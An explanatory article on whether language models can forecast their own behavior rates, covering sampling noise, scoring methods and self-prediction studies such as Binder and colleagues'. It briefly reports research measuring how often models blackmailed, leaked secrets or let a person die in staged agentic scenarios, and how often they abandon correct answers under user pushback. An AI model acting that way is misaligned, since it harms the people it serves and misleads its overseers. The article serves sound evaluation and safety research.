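# Can Language Models Forecast How Often They Will Behave in a Given Way?

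## What does it mean for a language model to forecast its own behavior?

A self-forecast is a language model's statement about what it would do in some situation, or how often it would do it, made before the behavior and separately from it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in a text called a prompt and produce a response. Self-forecasts can include how often a behavior would occur because the same model can respond to the same prompt differently each time. Researchers ask models to forecast, for example, whether they will refuse a request or drop a correct answer when a user objects, and then compare the forecasts with what the models do.

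### Where behavior rates come from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The software then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. Suppose a user makes a borderline request, and the model gives "Sorry" a 60% probability as the opening word and "Sure" 40%. Replies that open with "Sorry" mostly go on to decline, so whether the user gets help can depend on a single early draw.

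Temperature is a setting that controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At temperature 1, the 60% and 40% stay the same, and at 0.5 they become about 69% and 31%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which here is "Sorry".

In practice, even temperature 0 leaves some variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes it to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions, and on a shared server that order depends on how many other requests the machine is processing. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts then diverge. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical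 Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is worst in models that write out long reasoning before they answer, where an early difference affects all the text that follows. Outsiders also cannot always choose the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, written for programmers who use the model through OpenRouter, says that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting.

A behavior rate is the fraction of runs in which a model does a specified thing, such as refuse. Researchers measure it by resampling, which means running the same model on the same prompt many times. Psychologists have no equivalent because, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out, people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, whereas a model can start fresh on every run. A measured rate still has sampling error. For a true rate p and n independent runs, the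 standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, so if the true refusal rate is 50%, an estimate from 20 runs is typically off by about 11 percentage points.

The variation is large enough to matter for safety testing. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, running each request under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that initializes the random draws). Another model judged whether each response refused, partly complied or complied. Depending on the model tested, the verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, verdicts differed across five runs for 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Some of this variation comes from the judge's inconsistency, which Larsen could detect in part of the temperature-0 disagreements, but that does not explain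 the rise with temperature.

### Variation within a prompt and between prompts

Two models with the same 50% refusal rate can behave very differently. For example, two models might each receive ten borderline requests, ten times each. Model A refuses each request about five times in ten, at random, while model B always refuses five of the requests and never refuses the other five. Both refuse in 50 of their 100 runs. Model A's variation is all within prompts, because its response to the same request changes from run to run, whereas model B's is all between prompts, because its response depends only on which request it receives.

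The law of total variance quantifies this split. If each run scores 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and p is the refusal rate at a given prompt, then the total variance of the scores is the average of p(1 − p), which is the variation within prompts, plus the variance of p across prompts. Wang uses this law to separate the noise in test results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) does the same, and its worked example supplies the numbers for model C below.

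| Invented model | Refusal rate at each prompt | Overall rate | Variance within prompts | Variance between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% everywhere | 50% | 1/4 | 0 |
| B | 100% at half, 0% at the rest | 50% | 0 | 1/4 |
| C | spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 1/6 | 1/12 |

To predict what model B will do, a forecaster needs to know which topics, wordings or stated purposes turn a request from acceptable to refused. With that knowledge, the forecaster can predict every run correctly. For model A, a forecaster can at most know that the model is equally likely to refuse or comply, so even a perfect forecaster will get half the individual runs wrong. Always answering "50%" matches the overall refusal rate of both models, but it is exactly right for every prompt given to model A and badly wrong for every prompt given to model B. The kind of knowledge a study rewards therefore depends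 on how it scores forecasts.

Lowering the temperature can turn variation between answers to the same prompt into variation between prompts. Miller considers a test with one-word true-or-false answers and success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, like the refusal rates of model C. Setting the temperature to 0 rounds each rate to 0 or 1, which turns the model into model B and triples the variance between prompts from 1/12 to 1/4. The overall rate can also change. If the rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, setting the temperature to 0 raises their average from 67% to 75%. A forecast that is correct at one temperature can therefore be wrong at another, even for the same model and prompts.

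Real refusals mostly resemble model B, though a minority of prompts are closer to model A. In Larsen's closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of the requests got the same verdict in all 20 runs. Requests for copyrighted text were the main exception, and one of them got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, reports a sharper divide in four larger models, where at most one of 300 requests per model had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Gondil computed each rate from three responses, one to the original wording and one to each of two paraphrases. Three responses can only yield 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so almost no request could have landed in the middle of the scale, however the models would have behaved over 20 runs.

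### Four things a model can be asked

Questions about future behavior come in four kinds, which differ in what counts as the true answer. In every case, researchers obtain that answer in a fresh context, meaning a new session that doesn't include the forecast. Otherwise the forecast could help make itself true. For example, a model that had just written "I would refuse" might refuse in order to stay consistent with that statement.

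The simplest question is about a property of one response. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) showed a model a prompt and asked, for instance, what the second character of its response would be, whether it would answer with an even or an odd number, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked for a property because a model asked for its whole response could ignore the question and just respond to the prompt. They also barred the model from reasoning in writing before it answered, so it could not draft the response and inspect it. They then ran the original prompt separately at temperature 0 and compared the response with the prediction. Gondil tested refusals the same way. The model stated whether it would refuse a request and how confident it was, then received the request again with no memory of the first exchange.

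A forecast can be about the rate of a behavior at one fixed prompt, as in the question "If you received this request 100 times, how many times would you refuse?" One response can't establish that rate, so researchers have to sample the model repeatedly on the same prompt. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked to name an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If the model is asked to predict the second letter of its answer, a perfect forecast is "a" with a probability of 70%, because "cat" and "bat" share that letter. The model doesn't have to state the percentage to make such a forecast. Binder and colleagues sampled both the responses and the model's answers to the question about them, 20 times per prompt at temperature 1, and compared the two distributions.

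A model can also forecast its rate over a whole class of situations, as when it is asked, "On questions about law, how often would you abandon a correct answer if the user insisted on a different one?" In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured this tendency with questions from MMLU, a 57-subject multiple-choice exam. The model answered 20 questions in each subject, a scripted user pushed back, and the rate was the share of initially correct answers that the model gave up. This rate combines the two sorts of variation. A rate of 50% for law could mean that the model yields half the time on every question or that it always yields on half of them, and the forecaster has to get the mixture right without seeing it. Blandfort and Pawar generated the forecasts at temperature 0 but measured the behavior by repeated sampling. They note that this mismatch can shift the level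 of a forecast but does little harm to their main measure, which compares how forecasts and behavior rise and fall from one subject to the next.

Finally, researchers can ask a model how the rate would change after a perturbation, meaning a change to the prompt or setting such as a rewording or a removed hint, and then measure the rate again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that when Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short piece of code, 26 of 30 responses misstated the range of numbers that one function returns. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Here, they could ask the model whether the renaming would change its description of the range. The correct answer is yes, and researchers can check this without knowing why the names mislead the model.

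A change in a rate is harder to measure than the rate itself, because the errors in both measurements contribute. With 30 responses to each version and rates near 50%, the difference has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so an edit with no effect could easily seem to have a small one. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behavior if the rate moved by at least 50 points and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moved by 15 or less. They discarded the cases in between. Unlike the other questions described here, theirs came after the model had responded to the original prompt. The answer still counts as a forecast, since the model had not seen the run on the edited prompt. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) calls a question "prospective" if it comes before the response it concerns and "retrospective" if it comes after. Answers to retrospective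 questions describe past behavior, so they are not self-forecasts.

Some researchers ask these questions of models as released, while others first fine-tune the models, which means training them further on chosen examples. Binder and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned models on up to 30,000 questions about the models' own responses, each paired with the answer from a separate run.

### Why not simply run the model?

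All of these experiments are open to the objection that one can learn what a model does with a prompt by giving it the prompt. Binder and colleagues concede that their tasks have no practical application for this reason, and Karvonen and colleagues say the same of theirs. Thirty short responses cost very little, and a complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues, in which an AI agent devised 5 to 15 edited prompts, cost one or two dollars. When measurement is that cheap, a direct count is better than any forecast.

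Measuring a rate directly is harder when each run is long. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the model plays an airline's customer-service agent, and a simulated customer keeps demanding something that company policy forbids. Each episode can take 40 steps, and eight episodes give the rate for one task with a standard error of up to 18 percentage points. For another test, in which pressure on the agent builds over many turns, they capped the number of scenarios to limit the cost. Rare behavior takes many runs to measure, even when each run is short. If a model does something once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

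Other runs are dangerous because an agent with access to a company's live payment system or customer records can do real damage during the test. Researchers therefore stage such situations. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often models blackmailed someone, leaked secrets, or chose to let a person die in fictional scenarios written by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The resulting rates apply to the staged scenarios and don't directly measure how the same model would behave with real people and real systems.

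Some situations also cannot be tested before release because they do not exist yet. Users will send a released model prompts that no tester thought of, connect it to tools built after testing, and leave it to work alongside other people's agents. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research institute GovAI, Chan argues that real conditions vary too much for exhaustive testing and proposes checking how well a developer can predict results it has not seen. A regulator would build new tests, describe them to the developer, prevent the developer from running them, and compare the predictions with the results. A team of people makes the predictions in this proposal, but the same arrangement works when the model makes them. Chan also raises the objection that a developer who doubts its test results could run a wider range of tests instead of making predictions.

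More tests help, but they still leave some situations untested. A developer, a regulator or the model has to extrapolate to those, and the only way to find out how well a forecaster extrapolates is to test it on cases that someone can check. The experiments therefore use prompts that a researcher could run in minutes. If a forecaster does well on these prompts, that supports trusting its uncheckable forecasts only to the extent that the untested situations resemble the tested ones.

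## How is a self-forecast scored, and what does it have to beat?

Calibration measures how closely a self-forecast's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Discrimination measures how well the forecast separates cases where a behavior is likely from cases where it is not, even if the stated probabilities are too high or too low overall. A model can do well on one and poorly on the other, so researchers use several scores. They also need baselines for comparison, because a forecast can score well without containing anything specific to the model that made it.

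### Forecasts of a rate

Suppose a model forecasts how often it will abandon a correct answer under pushback in each of five subjects, and researchers then measure the rates. The numbers are invented.

| Subject | Self-forecast | Measured rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0% | 20% | −20 |
| Chemistry | 20% | 15% | +5 |
| History | 15% | 20% | −5 |
| Law | 10% | 35% | −25 |
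| Ethics | 30% | 60% | −30 |

Let fᵢ be the forecast in condition i, yᵢ the measured rate and C the number of conditions. The mean absolute error is (1/C) Σ|fᵢ − yᵢ|, here 85/5 = 17 points. The signed bias, (1/C) Σ(fᵢ − yᵢ), keeps the plus and minus signs and is −75/5 = −15 points, so this model understates how often it gives in, on average.

The Pearson correlation measures whether forecasts and rates rise and fall together:

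r = Σ(fᵢ − f̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(fᵢ − f̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where f̄ and ȳ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0.61 in the example. Adding 15 points to every forecast would remove the bias and cut the mean absolute error to 12 points, but the correlation would stay at 0.61.

When a behavior is rare, the forecast with the smaller error can also have the lower correlation with the true rates. If the true rates in five situations are 0%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 6%, a model that always answers "0%" has a mean absolute error of only 2 points, but its answers don't show that the last situation is the risky one. A model that answers 0%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 30% has an error of 8 points and a correlation of 1. The second set of answers is far more useful to a tester deciding where to look for problems. Blandfort and Pawar therefore use correlation as their main score. The correlation of a constant forecast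 is undefined because the formula divides by zero, so they count it as 0.

Correlations over few conditions are unreliable. Two unrelated lists of seven numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.4, positive or negative, by chance. Blandfort and Pawar had between 7 and 33 conditions per test, so they draw their conclusions from averages over many combinations of model and test.

### Forecasts of a single run

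The Brier score measures how well a model predicts whether it will refuse a particular request. It is the average of (f − o)², where f is the model's stated probability of refusing and o is 1 if it refuses and 0 if it complies. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the model refuses and 0.64 if it complies. If the true refusal rate is p, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when the model states the true rate. For example, if p is 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.22 for a forecast of 80%.

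The term p(1 − p) is the variation between runs of the same prompt, which no forecaster can remove. Even a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on the invented model A, which refuses each request half the time, but 0 on model B, whose refusals depend only on the request. Always answering "50%" scores 0.25 on both. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the behavior varies from run to run.

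Expected calibration error (ECE) isolates calibration. In the standard form that *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) sets out, researchers sort the forecasts into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct forecasts in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model makes 60 forecasts with 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 forecasts with 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which forecasts are wrong. ECE also depends on how forecasts are grouped into bins. Models tend to state a few round values such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small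 shift in a bin's edge can move many forecasts at once. In one test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Rescaling confidence* (2026), increasing the number of bins from 10 to 20 changed the ECE by about 13% of its value.

For yes-or-no forecasts, Gondil borrows two measures from signal detection theory, which began in radar engineering and which psychologists later took up to study perception. The hit rate H is the share of refused requests for which the model had predicted refusal. The false-alarm rate F is the share of answered requests for which it had also predicted refusal. Then

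d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. The sensitivity d′ measures discrimination, and the criterion c measures the lean toward one answer, with negative values meaning that the model predicts refusal too readily. With a hit rate of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 0.06, z(H) is 2.05 and z(F) is −1.55, which gives a d′ of about 3.6 and a criterion of about −0.25.

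Two forecasters with the same d′ can differ a good deal in accuracy. If the model complies with 90% of requests, the forecaster just described is right 94% of the time. If its criterion moves to −1 while d′ stays at 3.6, false alarms rise to 21% and accuracy falls to 81%. Gondil found a similar bias in Llama 3.1 405B, whose forecasts discriminated well but were right only 80% of the time.

The formula gives no finite value when a model makes no errors of one kind, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of cases of each type. *Rhythmic Modulation of Visual Perception by Continuous Rhythmic Auditory Stimulation* applies it to human vision. With this correction, 50 hits out of 50 give a z(H) of 2.3 and 500 out of 500 give 3.1, so a very high d′ partly reflects how many cases the researchers tested.

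### Error in the measured rate

Measured rates are themselves estimates. If a model does something in 10% of runs, a measurement from 20 runs has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/20), or about 6.7 percentage points. Even a perfect forecast of 10% would miss the measured rate by 5 points or more in about seven tests out of ten.

The standard error is also misleading in small samples. In 12% of such tests the behavior would not occur at all, and the formula would then give a standard error of zero, as if the rate were known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such error bars for fewer than a few hundred data points and recommends Bayesian intervals or methods designed for small samples. When a behavior never occurs in n runs, the upper limit of a 95% interval is about 3/n. Zero events in 300 runs are therefore still compatible with a true rate near 1%, which would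 produce that result about 5% of the time. That result can't settle whether "0%" or "0.5%" was the better forecast.

Related prompts add less information than the same number of independent prompts. Gondil's 900 data points per model come from only 300 requests, and a model that refuses a request will usually refuse its paraphrases too. Miller calls such groups clusters and finds that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, ignoring them makes the standard error a third of its correct size. Repeated runs on the same prompts reduce only the variation within prompts. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, four responses per prompt halve the variance of the overall rate, and more repeats can never reduce it by more than two thirds in total.

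Sampling error also limits how high a correlation can go. Let each measured rate y be the true rate t plus an independent error. A perfect forecaster states t, and the covariance of t with y is simply the variance of t. The correlation is therefore

Var(t) / √[Var(t) × Var(y)] = √[Var(t)/Var(y)]

The fraction under the last root is the reliability of the measurement, the share of the measured variation that is real. Its square root is the noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect forecaster could expect.

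Suppose five conditions have true rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and each is measured with 20 runs. The variance of the true rates is 0.02 and the average error variance is 0.0095, so the reliability is 0.68 and the ceiling on the correlation is 0.82. If the true rates are instead 26%, 28%, 30%, 32% and 34%, the ceiling falls to about 0.27. A correlation of 0.25 would be close to the ceiling in the second case but far below it in the first.

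Researchers don't know the true rates, so Blandfort and Pawar estimate the ceiling by simulation. For each model and test, they draw 300 pairs of artificial data sets from the measured rates and take the typical agreement within a pair as the reliability. This tends to set the ceiling too high. The simulation treats the measured rates as true, so it counts some of their noise as real variation. In the example with rates from 10% to 50%, the estimated ceiling would be about 0.87 instead of 0.82.

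They exclude any combination of model and test where reliability was below 0.5 or the behavior never varied. In nine combinations the model never misbehaved, so there was no ordering to predict. Excluding these is reasonable for a study of discrimination, but a model that correctly forecast 0% everywhere would get no credit for it.

### Baselines and controls

The simplest baseline is to always give the most common answer. Binder and colleagues point out that if a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always forecasting "even" is right 80% of the time. A forecaster has to do better than that to show that its answers depend on the prompt.

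It could still do so by learning patterns that anyone could learn from records of the model's behavior. To test for this, Binder and colleagues use cross-prediction, in which a different model, the outsider, forecasts the target's behavior. They fine-tune both models on the same number and mix of records of the target's behavior, then compare their forecasts on new tasks. If the target forecasts better, it may have privileged access, meaning it can use information about itself that an equally informed outsider cannot. A stronger model might forecast better because of its general ability, so they also swap the roles of target and outsider. *Would this change your answer?* applies the same control to forecasts about edited prompts, where the outsider did as well as the target.

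Comparing a model's self-forecast with another model's forecast is only fair if both models see the same evidence. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a model judges whether its own sentence was generated at a high or low temperature, and another model makes the same judgment from the same prompt and sentence. If the second model does equally well, the text was enough to tell. Blandfort and Pawar gave models written records of past behavior instead of fine-tuning them. Because some models are better at reading such records, the researchers had each of six models read the records of all six and checked whether each did better with its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) adapts the idea to explanations, replacing a model's explanation of its answer with one from a model in another family that gave the same answer.

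Even when a model beats an outsider in a fair comparison, similarity could explain the win, because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, and similar models may predict each other well. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore ask whether a model's answers predict its own word probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that models do have an advantage from access to their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show explicit awareness of their own processing. The source of the advantage matters little to someone who only wants accurate forecasts, but a great deal to the claim that a model can observe its own workings.

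The generic-agent question requires no second model. Researchers give the model the same information and ask the same forecasting question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". If the answers predict the model's behavior equally well, general knowledge of AI systems is enough to explain the success. The change of wording could also affect the result, since "would you" invites a statement of policy rather than the estimate invited by "how many agents would". A model might also picture its own response if the rest of the prompt still addresses it as "you". Blandfort and Pawar checked for this by also rewriting the descriptions in the third person, and in that version the correlations for the two questions differed by only 0.01.

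A model could still answer a question about agents in general by working out what it would do itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also average other models' forecasts of their own behavior and score that average against the target's behavior. If the average does at least as well as the target's own forecast, the target has shown no special knowledge of itself. But averaging cancels individual errors, so the average could score better even if each model knew something about itself. A further check is to score each model's forecasts separately against every model's behavior. If a model knows something about itself, its forecasts should fit its own behavior best.

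### The cross-model mean

The most demanding comparison is the cross-model mean, the average measured rate of other models in the same conditions. It doesn't require asking any model for a forecast. If most models give in more often on ethics than on chemistry, the cross-model mean will be higher for ethics. Blandfort and Pawar leave out of this mean any versions of the target that share its weights and differ only in their reasoning setting, since these would make the prediction too easy.

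A self-forecast can be informative without beating this mean. The mean uses measurements of other models in the same conditions being forecast, and a model asked about itself has no such data. When all models behave alike, the mean will be nearly perfect, and even complete self-knowledge could add almost nothing. Blandfort and Pawar instead use the mean to estimate how much of a model's behavior is specific to that model. If the mean correlates with the target's behavior at r and the noise ceiling is k, the model-specific share of the reliable variation is 1 − (r/k)². With r at 0.6 and k at 0.9, the share is 0.56. Their estimates run from about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions to 0.97 for breaking company policy, so a failed self-forecast is much stronger evidence of poor self-knowledge in the second case. These estimates are upper limits on what self-knowledge could add, because a model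 may be unable to report some of its model-specific behavior, and a ceiling set too high inflates the share.

The partial correlation measures whether the forecast contains information about the behavior that the cross-model mean does not. It subtracts from both the forecast and the behavior whatever a straight-line fit on the cross-model mean predicts, then correlates what is left. The table below shows the result for the model from the start of the section.

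| Subject | Cross-model mean | Measured rate | Rate left over | Self-forecast | Forecast left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10% | 20% | +10 | 0% | −5 |
| Chemistry | 20% | 15% | −5 | 20% | +10 |
| History | 30% | 20% | −10 | 15% | 0 |
| Law | 40% | 35% | −5 | 10% | −10 |
| Ethics | 50% | 60% | +10 | 30% | +5 |

The best-fitting line for the measured rate is the cross-model mean itself, and the best-fitting line for the self-forecast is half that mean. Multiplying the two left-over columns row by row gives −50, −50, 0, +50 and +50, which add up to zero, so the partial correlation is zero. The forecast's correlation of 0.61 with behavior comes entirely from the tendency all the models share to give in more often in some subjects than in others. The forecast contains no information about where this model differs from the rest.

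Suppose the model had instead forecast 35%, 20%, 15%, 20% and 35%. These numbers correlate with its behavior at only 0.51, which is lower than the original forecast's correlation and far below the cross-model mean's 0.86. But each number is exactly 25 points above its entry in the "rate left over" column, so the forecast's partial correlation is 1. It therefore identifies every way in which the model is unusual, despite its lower raw correlation.

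With real data, a positive partial correlation is necessary for self-knowledge but not sufficient. Blandfort and Pawar note that the forecast may be based on general clues in the test questions that the other models' average behavior doesn't reflect. Answers to the generic-agent question and answers from other models help detect this, because they would reflect the same clues.

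## Can a model predict its own answer to a single prompt?

A language model can learn to predict simple features of its own short answers, and it usually does this better than a different model trained on the same records. The main evidence comes from 2024 experiments by Binder and colleagues. Other researchers accept the results but dispute their interpretation. The model may have information about itself that no outsider has, or it may predict itself better because it resembles itself more than any other model does.

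### Training models on their own answers

Binder and colleagues tested three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5) and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded each model's responses to short prompts at temperature 0 and created a question about each response. The examples below come from their paper.

| Prompt | Recorded response | Question about the response | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
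| Complete the sentence "Early in 1931, the" | Kingdom of Nejd | What is the second character? | i |
| Give the next number after 1, 4, 6 | 2 | Is it even or odd? | even |
| Choose the source of the oxygen in photosynthesis from A, B, C and D | A | Is it either B or D? | no |
| Choose whether to raise prices (A) or not (B) | A | Is it the more wealth-seeking option? | yes |

They fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 of these questions. Training used six kinds of prompts, including Wikipedia sentences, sequences of countries and dilemmas about power. The test used six other kinds, including story sentences, sequences of animals and dilemmas about survival. The questions about the response stayed the same. For example, a model that had learned to give the second character of a Wikipedia completion had to give the second character of an animal's name, again without writing out its reasoning.

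Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on the new kinds of prompt from 32.6% to 49.4%. Part of that gain probably has little to do with self-prediction. Without fine-tuning, models refused about half of the questions or answered in the wrong form, for example with a whole word instead of one character, and Binder and colleagues counted all these replies as errors.

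The comparison between trained models avoids this problem because those models nearly always gave a usable answer. After training on its own records, Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy. GPT-4o, the stronger model overall, reached only 31.8% after training on the same records of Llama's behavior. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama 70B predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. A difference in general ability can't explain both results. A lack of examples doesn't explain GPT-4o's lower accuracy in predicting Llama either, since that accuracy leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 was an exception, with an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

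An accuracy near 50% is better than it sounds, because many of the questions have dozens of possible answers. But it is still far from full access to the model's own response, since a model that could reliably work out its response in advance should rarely be wrong about the first word.

The self-prediction advantage disappeared on a more important behavior, sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Binder and colleagues tested this by training models to predict whether they would change an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama 70B predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behavior, predicted Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

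Predicting long responses was even harder. Most models could not beat the baseline of always guessing the most common answer when asked whether their film review would be positive, how long a response would be, or what they would name a story's main character. The skill also didn't extend to other kinds of self-knowledge. On a test of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, the trained GPT-4o improved from 26% to 41% on one task that closely resembles the training, but its overall score rose only from 47% to 48%.

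### From single predictions to frequencies

All of those accuracies concern the response at temperature 0. To test whether the predictions also reflect how often a model gives each answer, Binder and colleagues compared 20 responses with 20 predictions, all sampled at temperature 1, for each of 1,000 held-out prompts. The model that says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% should predict "a" as the second letter about 14 times in 20 and "e" about 6 times if it is well calibrated.

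For each prompt, the researchers calculated how often each letter occurred in the responses and how often the model predicted it. They sorted the letters into bins by their frequency in the responses, took the gap between the average actual and average predicted frequency in each bin, and averaged the gaps. On animal sequences, training Llama 70B to predict itself cut this error from 23.0 to 8.7. Cross-prediction training only cut it to 21.3.

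The improvement was surprising because the training examples contained no frequencies. Each example paired a prompt with a feature of the most likely response. For the animal prompt, the recorded response would be "cat" and the training answer would be "a", the same as if the model said "cat" 99% of the time. A model that learned only to match these examples would therefore answer "a" in all 20 runs.

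The training answer can differ from the most common outcome. Suppose a model says "cat" 40% of the time, "dog" 30% and "fox" 30%. The most likely response is "cat", so the training answer for the second letter is "a", although the second letter is "o" in 60% of responses. To predict "o" 60% of the time, the model would have to get that frequency from somewhere other than its training examples. Binder and colleagues also found good calibration for the second and third most likely features, which the training examples did not include.

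The fall from 23.0 to 8.7 applies to only one feature on one kind of prompt. Llama 70B also had a clear calibration advantage when predicting the first word of its response, but not when predicting whether its choice would match an ethical description or fall within a given set of options. GPT-4o had an advantage on more features.

None of the models stated a percentage. The researchers obtained the frequencies by counting repeated predictions, which takes as many runs as counting the behavior itself. To state "70%" in a single answer, a model would also have to convert its internal probabilities into a number, and these experiments do not show that it can.

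### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models might work by self-simulation, computing the response internally and then extracting the requested feature from it. A language model produces the probabilities for the next token in one pass through a stack of layers. In their example, a model is asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount". The earlier layers would work out the completion "Fuji", much as they would if the sentence stood alone. Later layers would then extract the second character, and the model would output "u" without writing "Fuji".

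This could also explain the calibration. An ordinary pass ends in a probability for every token. Suppose the intermediate result of a self-simulation has the same form, with weights of 60% on "cat", 30% on "bear" and 10% on "bat". Later layers could replace each animal with its second letter and add the weights for matching letters, which gives 70% for "a" and 30% for "e". Sampling the prediction repeatedly would then reproduce the right frequencies. The model would not need to remember how often it had said "cat" before, because the frequencies would come from the same computation that produces the behavior.

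A model can't produce a long response in one pass. A 100-word review takes more than 100 passes, and each new word depends on the words already drawn. With just two plausible words at each of 20 steps, there are more than a million possible continuations. The model might still guess that its review will be positive because its reviews usually are, but an outsider with the same records could make the same guess. A long response may be easier to forecast if its outcome depends mostly on the first word, as it does in many refusals. A rate across many different prompts would be harder to forecast, since the model would have to simulate a separate response to each.

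Binder and colleagues inferred all this from behavior and didn't look for the two steps inside a model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a criterion that could help, which is whether a model shares internal computation between making a decision and reporting on it. If the model simulates itself to produce the report, some computation should be shared.

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning just teaches the model to ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and answer the question "What is the second letter of the next animal in this list?" That takes two steps of reasoning in a single pass, but it doesn't require the model to represent itself. This explanation fits the accuracy and calibration results about as well. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants a correct forecast, but it matters more to anyone who hopes the same training will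 let models report their goals or habits, because skill at two-step questions gives little reason to expect that.

### The dispute over privileged access

GPT-4o and Llama 70B come from different companies and were trained on different data. Even after GPT-4o is trained on 30,000 examples of Llama's behavior, its own tendencies still influence its predictions. Song, Hu and Mahowald therefore argue that Binder and colleagues did not rule out similarity as the explanation.

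The researchers tested 21 open models without fine-tuning, some of which differed only in the random seed used in training. The first experiment used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, the researchers measured how much more probability a model assigned to one sentence than to the other. They also asked the model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

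Song, Hu and Mahowald concentrated on 294 pairs that divided the models, since a pair on which all models agree can't be used to test for self-knowledge. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. It was higher between more similar models, but a model's answers didn't match its own probabilities any better than similarity alone would predict. They found the same result in a second experiment, in which the models chose which of two words better continued a text. The texts included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct answer that would lead the models to agree.

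This is a sound objection to the design of cross-prediction, but weaker evidence about forecasts. A model can answer "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" well from what it has learned about grammar, without using the probabilities it would assign to the two sentences. The models also had no training in self-prediction, and most of the models Binder and colleagues tested were also poor at it before training. Song, Hu and Mahowald acknowledge that larger, closed models might give a different result.

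The most informative test would combine the two designs by fine-tuning a near twin on the target's records and asking it the questions that Binder and colleagues asked. In their closest comparison, GPT-4o predicted GPT-4, which has the same developer. GPT-4o's accuracy leveled off at about 36%, compared with 49.6% for GPT-4 predicting itself. These two models are much less alike than two versions of one model with different seeds, so the gap doesn't show whether a model can predict itself better than a near twin can.

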